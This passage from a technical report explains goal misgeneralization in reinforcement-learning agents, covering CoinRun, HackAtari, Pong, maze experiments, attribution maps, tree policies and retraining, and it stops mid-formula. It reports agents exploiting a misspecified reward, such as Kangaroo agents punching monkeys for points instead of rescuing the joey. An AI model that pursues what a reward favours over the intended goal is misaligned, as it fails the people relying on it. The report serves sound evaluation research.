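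Suppose a walk of 10 steps always takes the only best move towards one of 100 possible goals. If a walker heading for that goal moves at random with probability ε, and a random move is the best one a quarter of the time, the chance of the best move at each step is 1 − ¾ε. Averaging (1 − ¾ε)¹⁰ over ε from 0 to 1 gives about 0.12, and dividing by the 100 goals gives 0.0012. Purely random movement would produce the same walk about once in a million attempts, so the walk is more than 1,000 times as likely if the walker is heading for a goal.

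The researchers compared four kinds of trajectory. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Trajectory | −log p, agent model | −log p, device model | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
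| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If the two models are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a policy is an agent is 1 / (1 + e^(A − D)), where A and D are the numbers in the agent and device columns. For the wandering policy, the rounded numbers give 0.05, close to the reported 0.0674. This policy moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed its old route. Fifty random choices among four moves have a −log p of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The device model therefore did about as well as guessing, and the agent model did slightly worse.

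The misdirected policy and the one that always finds the goal both score 0.9999. An evaluator can therefore use this measure to check that a policy has kept its skills, but needs the reward to tell whether it pursues the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues generated all these trajectories from simple rules, so the results show that the method works in clear-cut cases but leave open whether it works on trained networks. They acknowledge that choosing a useful set of possible goals is generally hard and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger tasks. For a game such as CoinRun, it is more practical to check whether the character still gets past the obstacles.

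### A wrong guess about the cue

An agent that keeps its skills may be relying on a different shortcut from the one the evaluator suspects. In CoinRun, an agent that goes right and one that goes to the final wall do equally badly when the coin moves, but they need different remedies. If the evaluator thinks the wall is the cue and adds training levels where the coin is at the far right but away from any wall, an agent that goes right will still earn full reward.

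Langosco and colleagues separated the two explanations by making the final wall passable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting, while one that had learned to go right should carry on. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and continued right. If the cases are independent, the true rate is at least 97% at the 95% confidence level.

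This is strong evidence for "go right" over "go to the wall", but other rules could produce the same behaviour. One is "move away from the start", since the character always starts on the left. That rule is an unlikely explanation because the agent's network had no memory and received only one image at a time, so it had no record of where it had started.

A similar ambiguity arose in a maze game with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. During the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

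The agent might have done this because it had learned to stock up on keys before opening chests. But it also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory, a display in the corner of the screen that shows the keys it already has. An attraction to anything that looks like a key can explain this behavior, but stocking up cannot.

### Harder tasks and easier games

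A test change can make a task harder for any agent, whatever it has learned. HackAtari, the collection of modified Atari games, addresses this by including many changes that should make the games easier. *HackAtari* (2024) described 50 modifications of 16 games. By 2025, Blüml and colleagues had expanded the collection to more than 224 modifications of 33 games. They took lower scores on the easier versions as a sign of shortcuts.

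They tested five kinds of agent that learn from screen images (DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA) and several *object-centric* agents, which receive either object positions or images with the background masked out. Each agent trained on 200 million frames of the original game, with sticky actions to prevent it from memorising action sequences, then played 30 episodes of each version.

Every kind of agent scored lower overall on the modified games. The smallest drop was 20%, for SCoBots, a type of object-centric agent from Delfosse and colleagues. IMPALA's average on the modified games was still above the human expert scores that the researchers used as a reference, so a large drop does not necessarily mean that an agent plays badly.

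The human study tested whether the modified games were easier than the originals, or at least no harder. The researchers recruited 160 people online and kept data from 128. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a modified version for 15. People generally maintained their scores, which is good evidence that most of these changes do not make the games harder for people.

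The comparison between people and agents is less fair. People always played the modified version last, so extra practice could have offset some of the added difficulty. The researchers also chose modifications on which most agents had done worse, which makes the gap between people and agents larger than it would be for randomly chosen modifications. Only eight or nine people played each of the 15 games.

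Even if a modified game is easier to play, it may offer fewer points or test something other than the suspected cue. The table lists some of the modifications and possible reasons for a drop other than a shortcut.

| Game | Modification | Another possible reason for a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | The agent can no longer earn points by punching monkeys |
| River Raid | The agent can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | Shooting earns fewer points |
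| Ms. Pac-Man | A different maze | The new maze may require different routes |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | The agent has never seen stationary traffic |
| Space Invaders | Shields shifted right by one or three pixels | The network may be sensitive to tiny changes in the image |

Kangaroo is the clearest case where a misspecified reward, rather than a shortcut, could explain the drop. The player is a mother kangaroo whose official goal is to climb to her captured joey, and removing the monkeys makes the climb safer. But Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than rescuing the joey, and that agents tend to learn to do this. An agent that had learned exactly what the reward favours would therefore lose its main source of points when the monkeys disappeared.

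An evaluator can check whether the modified game offers fewer points by estimating the highest score attainable in each version. If an expert player earns 10,000 points in the original game and 2,000 in the modified one, an agent whose score falls from 8,000 to 1,600 has earned 80% of the expert's score in both.

Pong avoids most of these problems. The opponent's height and the ball's height are more than 99% correlated, and the ball flickers. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the flickering makes the opponent a more reliable signal than the ball. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent freezes after returning the ball. The scoring is unchanged, and the opponent should be easier to beat because it has been standing still.

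When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, their ordinary agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. The researchers then trained an object-centric agent with the opponent removed from its inputs. It played well whether or not the opponent was visible, often by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. An agent can therefore play well without seeing the opponent, so the ordinary agents' scores must have fallen because of something those agents had learned or failed to learn.

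### Unfamiliar images

A neural network can also fail on an easier game because the screen looks unlike anything in its training data, as may happen with the stationary cars in Freeway. Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes alone could make scores collapse. These changes do not make the game harder, because the rules, movements and points stay the same, but they also do not break a link such as the one between the two objects in Pong.

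Reliance on colour could also count as a shortcut if the designers wanted the agent to recognise objects by shape or movement. A drop in the recoloured game would then support a claim about colour, but it would be little evidence of whether the same agent would follow a frozen opponent.

Neural networks can fail on easier tasks even when the change does not target any particular cue. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2025) trained agents in a football simulation against eleven opponents, then removed one opponent at random. Neural-network agents struggled against the remaining ten, while agents based on *gradient-boosted trees*, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, maintained their performance.

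A drop in score on an easier game is stronger evidence of a shortcut when agents without one rarely do worse. Suppose half of a group of agents rely on a shortcut, and 95% of those do worse on the modified game. If only 5% of the others also do worse, an agent whose score drops has a 95% chance of relying on a shortcut. If 60% of the others do worse because the images are unfamiliar, the chance is only 61%. The results with recoloured games suggest that a substantial share of agents that learn from images could do worse without relying on a shortcut, so HackAtari's drops do not show on their own that every agent relies on one.

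If a correlation was perfect in training, a test that breaks it has to show the agent a combination it has never seen, such as a Pong screen with the ball near the top and the opponent near the bottom. An evaluator can still estimate how much unfamiliarity lowers performance by adding a control change that is just as noticeable but leaves the suspected link intact. In Pong, the evaluator could change the opponent's colour while it continues to follow the ball. If the agent still wins after the colour change but loses to a frozen opponent of the usual colour, general sensitivity to new images is a poor explanation for the loss.

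Testing agents that receive coordinates instead of images can also rule out an unfamiliar picture as the cause of a drop. In Blüml and colleagues' comparison, one such agent's Pong score fell from 19 to −20 when the opponent was lazy. Scores range from −21 to 21, so the agent went from winning nearly every point to losing nearly every point. The combination of coordinates was still new, but both paddles and the ball stayed within their usual range. Other object-centric agents did much better on the same test, so a frozen opponent does not always defeat an agent that trained against a moving one.

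Pong is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than most of the collection. The modified game is easier, another agent can solve a version without the cue, and the failure occurs even without images.

An added object can also cause a drop without serving as a cue. Fuhrer and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent had to fetch a ball of a given colour. During training, they put an extra object in a random position, so its position could not indicate where the target was. Even a purple box, which shared neither shape nor colour with the balls, stopped some of the neural networks from learning the task. Objects that looked more like the balls did more harm.

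### Value estimates and attribution maps

Looking inside an agent could help an evaluator choose between these explanations, but the evaluator has to look at the part that chooses actions, called the *actor* in PPO. The CoinRun agent's critic, which doesn't choose actions, gave high value estimates at the end of the level with or without a coin, which might suggest that the agent was heading for the wall.

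The test with a passable wall showed that the actor and the critic had learned from different cues. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The character then walked through the wall and kept going, even though the estimate fell. An evaluator who relied on the critic would have correctly concluded that the coin mattered little, but would have been wrong about what the agent was pursuing instead.

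*Attribution maps* highlight the parts of an input that affect a network's output. Researchers used one kind, saliency maps, on Sonic and Amidar. One common method calculates the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. When Langosco and colleagues applied this method to the critic, the maps highlighted the final wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes also highlighted enemies and saws.

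The direction of the effect was often hard to interpret, so Langosco and colleagues considered only the size of each effect. For example, a saw, which kills the character, sometimes appeared to raise the estimated reward. They concluded from the maps alone that the wall seemed more important than the coin but that the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing images with and without the coin gave a clearer answer because it measured the effect of the whole object.

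A gradient can miss such an effect. Suppose an output equals the coin's brightness, capped at 1. If the brightness is 2, changing it slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, but removing the coin would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

In Pong, the performance of PPO and DQN agents collapsed when the opponent was hidden, but the maps Delfosse and colleagues produced for these agents were misleading. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a reader could easily conclude that the agents tracked the ball and aimed it past the opponent.

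The maps may have been right about which pixels affected the output. An agent might use the ball's horizontal position to judge when the ball will arrive and the opponent's vertical position to judge where. Both objects would then light up on the map, as they would for an agent that plays as intended. The map shows that the ball matters, but not that the agent uses it to decide how high to put its paddle.

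Feature attributions for individual objects are easier to read than pixel maps, but they have similar limits. Fuhrer and colleagues planted a correlation in their grid world by placing a red box beside the ball the agent had to fetch. They then tested the agents with the box beside a different ball and with no box. The tree-based agents outperformed the neural networks in every arrangement.

The researchers examined the agents with SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. It averages how much adding each input changes the output across the possible orders of adding them. For the final action of one successful episode, the target ball received the most positive credit in the tree-based agent, followed by the instruction that named it. The neural network relied more on the squares around the target, and the instruction received negative credit.

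This fits the idea that the network used the box or its surroundings as a cue. But it describes one action in one episode, and the squares around a ball may also matter because the agent has to walk through them. The tests with the box elsewhere are better evidence, but the trees scored higher in every arrangement, which makes it harder to know how much of the networks' lower score comes from the planted cue. Comparing each agent's score when the box is beside the target with its score when the box is beside another ball would separate reliance on the cue from general skill.

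### Causal models of the game

Attribution maps describe an agent, but an evaluator also needs to know what actually causes what in the game. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* introduces a tool called COMET, which tries to reconstruct a game's rules from its memory:

1. It records the screen and the contents of memory while someone plays, and detects the objects on the screen.
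2. It searches for formulas that link each visible property to a memory value. The ball's height, for example, might equal one stored value minus 14.
3. It searches for formulas that predict how each of those values changes from one step to the next, and repeats the search for any new values that appear in the formulas.
4. A language model labels the values, for example as the ball's vertical speed.

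The researchers ran COMET on about 8,000 steps of human play in Pong and in Freeway. It correctly recovered the objects' positions and the ball's speed. They checked other values by changing them and watching the screen. For instance, setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero should make the ball move straight up or down.

However, COMET, a tool for uncovering causes, also picked up a spurious correlation in Pong, as the agents had. Its model used the ball's vertical speed as the opponent's speed because the two nearly always matched. The real rule compares the positions of the ball and the paddle, but the search favoured the simpler formula.

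More recordings of ordinary play would not reliably correct this. The researchers propose letting COMET change the ball's speed itself and check whether this directly changes the opponent's speed. They also suggest having a language model choose the more plausible rule.

A correct model of Pong would show that the opponent follows the ball, which makes the opponent a likely cue, but not whether a particular agent uses it. COMET also requires access to a simulator's internal memory, which is available for Atari games but not for the physical world.

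### Policies that people can read

An evaluator can avoid some guesswork by using a policy simple enough to read. A *decision tree* reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the example of a bank that asks in turn whether an applicant already has a loan, whether their balance is high enough, and whether they are old enough. A tree policy works the same way, but its output is an action.

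*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) uses a decision-tree policy called SYMPOL to find a shortcut in a grid world called DistShift. The agent has to get past lava to reach a goal in the top-right corner, and neither the lava nor the goal moves during training. The agent sees the three-by-three block of squares around it, and each split in the tree tests whether a certain object is in one of those squares.

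The tree solved the training task, but the researchers could see from its questions that it had mainly learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had also learned not to step into lava, but not how to get around it. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. Neural-network agents also got stuck, but nobody could have read the reason from their parameters.

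This result makes it harder to distinguish a shortcut from lost skills. The agent had relied on an incidental feature of the training level, since following the wall worked only because the layout was fixed. But when the layout changed, it got stuck rather than travelling competently to a wrong destination. The agent-device comparison might well classify it as a device, because it reacts to nearby squares instead of heading for a place. Getting stuck is therefore a capability failure, but an agent that gets stuck may still have learned a shortcut.

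Reading a tree is reliable only if the tree is the policy that acts. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it. The SYMPOL paper compared the trained policy's reward with that of the tree people would read. For trees fitted to a trained network, the average gap was 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations, depending on the method. For SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly, the gap was almost zero. In Pendulum, a simple balancing task, the network scored −191 on average and a small imitation tree scored −1,251, so the tree could hardly have described the network faithfully.

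A good score would not prove the imitation is faithful either. In DistShift, the imitation trees scored 0.952 and 0.954, and the neural network scored 0.951. A tree that follows the wall and a network that goes to the top right could both earn full reward there, as two different rules did in the box maze.

The Pong agent that first showed the reliance on the opponent was also an imitation tree. In the situation Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles. They treated this as a hypothesis about the original networks and tested those networks with the opponent hidden or frozen.

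Directly trained trees avoid the problem of imitation but can be worse at the task. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, SYMPOL's tree averaged −57 and the neural network averaged 241. Someone who plans to use the network can read the tree for ideas about which cues the task offers, but still has to change those cues and watch what the network does.

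## What decides which cue an agent learns

When two features predict reward equally well, reward alone cannot determine which one an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could recognise it by colour or shape but not by position. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, which suggests that it had relied mainly on colour.

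When several cues predict reward equally well, the network and the training method determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals based on features that are simple or that the network tends to favour, and to favour goals that give feedback more often than the intended one. An agent might also favour a feature because it learned that feature earlier.

### Features that are easier to pick up

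Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They trained networks to sort examples into two classes using two features, and made one feature more available by scaling up its values before mixing both into the input. When each feature matched the correct class 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. This bias towards the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear ones.

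In a version with images, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. A standard image network favoured the colour of the larger object, even when it was less predictive. By this reasoning, a floor that fills most of the picture is an easier cue to learn than a box that fills one cell. But these networks were classifiers, trained with the correct answer for every example. The bias could be stronger or weaker in a reinforcement learning agent, which learns only from the rewards its actions bring.

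The *optimiser*, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training, can also affect which feature the network uses. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained image networks on handwritten digits with one added bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. They then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network trained with SGD, a basic optimiser, followed the digit more often than the pixel. The network trained on the same images with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, followed the pixel more often. The researchers suggest this is because SGD learns the strongest feature first, while Muon learns all the features at about the same rate.

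Other factors may also affect which cue an agent learns, such as the pretrained network inside a robot policy or, as *Spurious Tool Use* found, how well a language-model agent can already do its task.

### Features that pay off more often

In the maze game Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns reward and uses up a key. Agents trained with scarce keys kept collecting keys they could not use. Langosco and colleagues tentatively suggest that the agents learned to collect keys because this goal is less sparse than opening chests.

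Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. In training, every key is worth one reward, so an agent loses almost nothing by always going for the next key. In the test, only 3 keys are useful, but the agents made the same mistake of collecting extra keys, which delays the reward.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of frequency. An agent that uses every key picks up one key for each chest it opens, so the two events are about equally common in training. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it doesn't require the agent to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. A better test would use two cues that are equally visible and reliable, and make one appear more often.

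An agent may also go for keys that have never earned it a reward in the maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a text map of a maze and had it choose each move towards a goal. When the maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route went towards the key. The researchers had not trained the model in these mazes, so rewards there cannot explain why it went for the key. Earlier training on text in which keys are useful might explain it, but so might the prompt's description of keys and doors.

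### Features learned earlier

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Even after a network had learned all of them, its internal representations favoured some over others, depending on the features' complexity, their frequency in the data and the order in which they were learned. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching a network the harder of two features first narrowed the gap between them, but that learning order did not fully explain the gap. How easy a feature is to learn and when it is learned therefore seem to have partly separate effects.

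*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how agents tend to overfit early experience, which harms later learning. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have since turned to explanations they can measure inside the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding. This work is mainly about whether an agent can keep learning, whereas Brown and Young examined how earlier training affects which goal it pursues.

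### Colour, shape and training history

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape. There were 12 possible goals, combining three colours (black, blue and red) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. The main analysis therefore covers 108 agents, 12 with one training stage and 96 with two.

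The tests added green and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600 in total. The preference scores correctly predicted the agents' preferences in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This average covers a larger set of about 300 agents, some of which had trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze. Training did not require such consistency, because the agents earned reward only for reaching one particular object at each stage.

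Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But whether colour or shape had more influence depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, while one trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses.

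On average, agents trained in two stages retained goals from the first stage. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue objects and diamonds much more than one trained only on red crosses.

When both goals shared a feature, that feature became more influential and made the new feature harder to learn. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. This is probably because an agent that already goes to red objects can collect the new reward immediately, so it gains little from learning the new shape. In some of these runs, reward did not drop when the goal changed. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

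### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They call the method *latent policy gradients*. It represents each agent by ten hidden, or latent, numbers instead of the 4.8 million parameters in its network, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, for four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for red and a one for cross.
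2. Give the object a value v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of latent numbers, and S is a matrix that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others.
3. Turn the values into choices. If the maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 represents the option of reaching neither.
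4. Simulate a training stage by repeatedly adjusting w to increase J = P + τh(P), where P is the predicted probability of reaching the goal and h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). The second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
5. If there is a second stage, repeat the previous step with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. All the agents share these 57 fitted numbers.

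If there is no extra object in the maze, each adjustment to w is proportional to

(1 − τv) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ.

This becomes zero when the goal's value v reaches 1/τ, so learning stops there. With the fitted τ of 0.698, the simulated agent would then reach its goal about 81% of the time.

A simplified example shows how this produces the effects of training history. Suppose the target value is 100, every feature starts at 0, and training on one feature does not affect the others. Each training stage then splits whatever is still missing from 100 between the goal's two features, in proportion to their strengths. In the fitted model, these strengths are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond.

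| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 56 | 0 | 44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 71 | 29 | 44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 71 | 66 | 29 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 56, which leaves only 44 to learn, so the cross shape gains 29 instead of 66. The diamond shape keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning predicts a similar effect, called blocking. If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

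The next table compares the full model with simpler versions. The error measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones for the three outcomes (the first object, the second object or neither). For the middle column, the researchers fitted each version to one-stage agents and then used it to predict two-stage agents.

| Version | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
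|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Ignores effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

Fitting a separate score for every object and every agent gives an error of 0.092, the lowest possible for a model of this type. The full model therefore closes about 79% of the gap in error between uniform guessing and that limit. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers its accuracy to 79.0%. These accuracies come from agents used to fit the model, but the error on held-out training histories was 0.153, so overfitting had little effect.

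The version that uses only the last stage does much worse, which is good evidence that earlier goals matter. But ignoring the order of the stages barely increases the error across all agents, so which goals an agent trained on usually matters more than their order.

Evaluators cannot yet use the model to predict which cue a single new agent will learn, because they must first fit it to many trained agents. It also assumes that the relevant features are known and that their values add together. Brown and Young tested it with one kind of network in one kind of maze.

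### Why the two maze studies disagree

Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to follow colour, while Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape. One possible reason is that shape was hard to see in the gem maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the game shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it. In a sample of levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, each object was only one to four coloured pixels. Brown and Young's agents saw each object in a cell of 16 by 16 pixels.

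The missing lines also make the 89% result less impressive. Suppose an agent has no preference between the two objects, goes to whichever one it can see, and is equally likely to reach either one first when it sees both or neither. It would reach the gem first about 65% of the time, because the gem is visible more often. The 89% result is still well above this.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which the agent could see the shapes, and trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers counted reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference, because agents stepped on an invisible object by accident in about 20% of episodes.

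When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, and they hypothesise that each agent learned to find the yellow line mainly through one of these channels. An agent that used the green channel could then go to a green line, and an observer might think it was following shape.

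Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea by making agents choose between a red line and a green line on plain black backgrounds. The agents split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. These choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The hypothesis explains much but not all of the behaviour. For example, 100 agents trained on a red line, which was visible in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain.

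The choice of colours may also have affected Brown and Young's comparison. In their fitted model, the four shapes used as goals have an average strength of 6.2, compared with 3.6 for the three colours. Without black, the colour average rises to 4.7, so black accounts for only part of the difference.

The studies also used different networks and amounts of training. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps, while Brown and Young trained each of theirs for 3 million steps per stage. Any of these differences could have contributed, but neither study varied them separately, so we can only guess which ones mattered. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history, so some of their individual results may be due to chance. Neither study gives an evaluator enough reason to assume that agents generally prefer colour or shape.

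### Cues too faint to test

An agent can pass a test for a shortcut because the cue was too faint for it to learn. Suppose an experimenter links the box's position to a slight tint in the floor, and the tint almost disappears when the game shrinks the image. If the agent still finds the box after the experimenter reverses the link, the result is weak evidence that it would ignore a clearly blue floor.

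In the experiment with handwritten digits, SGD did better than Muon at recognising digits without the added pixel if that pixel had been faint, but Muon did better if it had been bright. If Dragutinović and colleagues had tried only one brightness, they could have reached the wrong conclusion about which optimiser was less vulnerable to the cue.

A cue can also be visible too rarely to be worth learning. Suppose a cue in the corridor example always identifies the correct end but is visible in only 20% of levels. An agent that can't see the box can succeed in at most 50% of levels without the cue and 60% with it. An agent that can see the box has little to gain from the cue.

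An evaluator should therefore inspect the images the agent receives and count how often the cue is visible. The evaluator can also train another agent that sees only the cue, as in the Sonic scoreboard experiment, to check whether that kind of network can learn to use it. If that agent does no better than one that sees nothing, the cue is too faint for the test or the training was too short. The evaluator can then make the cue clearer until some agents learn the shortcut and fail the test. Passing the test with the clearer cue is better evidence that an agent ignores it.

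The causal factor also has to be visible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that an agent that often cannot see the line might learn a search rule, such as following the left-hand wall. If it then ignores a visible line in the test, the cause may be the low resolution of its training images, and sharper images alone might fix the problem.

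## Retraining the agent and testing it again

Once a test shows that an agent goes to the corner instead of the box, its developers can change the training levels, how the training procedure chooses among them, or what the network learns from its data. They then have to test the new agent, because a fix that works in one task may fail in another.

Retraining can continue from the old agent or start from scratch. Continuing takes less computation, but behaviour learned early can persist. Brown and Young's agents still went for objects that had earned rewards only in the first stage of training. When Dunion and colleagues reversed the link between body and colour and continued training, some of their standard agents recovered, but others did not return to the best policy. Most of the results below come from agents trained from scratch.

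### Varying the factor in training

The simplest remedy is to put the box in other places during training. To do this, the developers need to know which factor to vary and be able to vary it in the simulator.

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents much less likely to run past it, and higher percentages helped more.

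Shah and colleagues moved many coins a short distance, spreading them over the rightmost 20% of the level, instead of moving a few coins a long way. Their agents also collected coins elsewhere in the level. These agents had memory and trained on about 100 million levels with a different algorithm, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Shah and colleagues also made the coin invisible, which barely changed the score of the agent trained with the coin at the end. This check is worth repeating after retraining, because an agent that has learned to seek the coin should collect fewer coins when it can't see them.

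Agents in the maze needed much more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

The factor to vary may also be less obvious than an object's position, such as the length of training episodes. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, the agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. When tested in episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced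 periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

### Why some tasks need more variation

The share of levels that break the link is only part of the explanation. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell of a five-by-five region, it is outside the corner cell in 96% of levels. An agent that goes to the corner cell and stays there would often miss it, but an agent that goes to the top-right area and then looks for cheese nearby would do well in every training level. So a shortcut can remain even when most levels break the link. A few levels with cheese in distant parts of the maze would count against both rules.

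Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner and otherwise within a region around that corner. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly when tested on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the size of the region.

This reasoning does not explain why coins near the end were enough in CoinRun, where an agent could have learned to go right first and look for the coin later. The difference may come from how each game is shown to the agent. CoinRun's image follows the character, so a nearby coin looks much the same anywhere in the level. The maze image shows the whole maze, so cheese in a new place appears in a part of the image where the network has never seen it. Neither study tested this explanation.

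A more prominent cue can also require more exceptions. In the maze with a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent a grid of zeros and ones for each kind of object. Their main experiments included six copies of the dish's grid and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish an easier cue to learn. Domain randomization was fairly reliable with a single copy of each, even when few levels separated the dish from the cheese, but extra copies of the dish's grid made it much less reliable.

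The amount of return a mistake loses may also matter. If a share α of levels are distinguishing and the shortcut loses an average return of L in each, the shortcut lowers the average return over all levels by αL. In the dish maze, touching the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes to the wrong object loses the whole reward. In Keys and Chests, collecting an unnecessary key mostly delays the next reward. With the discount factor used in training, a reward that arrives 20 steps later is worth about 2% less.

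This fits the domain randomization thresholds in these two tasks, about 1% and 10%. But in the corner maze, an agent that waits in an empty corner also loses the whole reward, and the threshold there was about 10% too. Developers therefore have to try several percentages.

Training for longer is a poor substitute for adding more distinguishing levels. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the dish mazes, agents gradually stopped following the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps of domain randomization worked less well than 200 million steps of most of the methods in the next two sections.

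### Average return and the worst case

Ordinary training maximises average return, and a rare failure hardly affects that average. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the best possible return in every level is 1. The table compares an agent that seeks the box but is slightly slow with one that goes to the corner perfectly.

| Agent | Return in ordinary levels | Return in distinguishing levels | Average return | Largest shortfall |
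|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the box | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Goes to the corner | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Both agents have the same average, so training that only guarantees an average within 0.01 of the best possible could produce either one, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in their first theorem.

The last column shows the largest *regret*. A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return it actually earns:

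G(π; Λ) = max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ).

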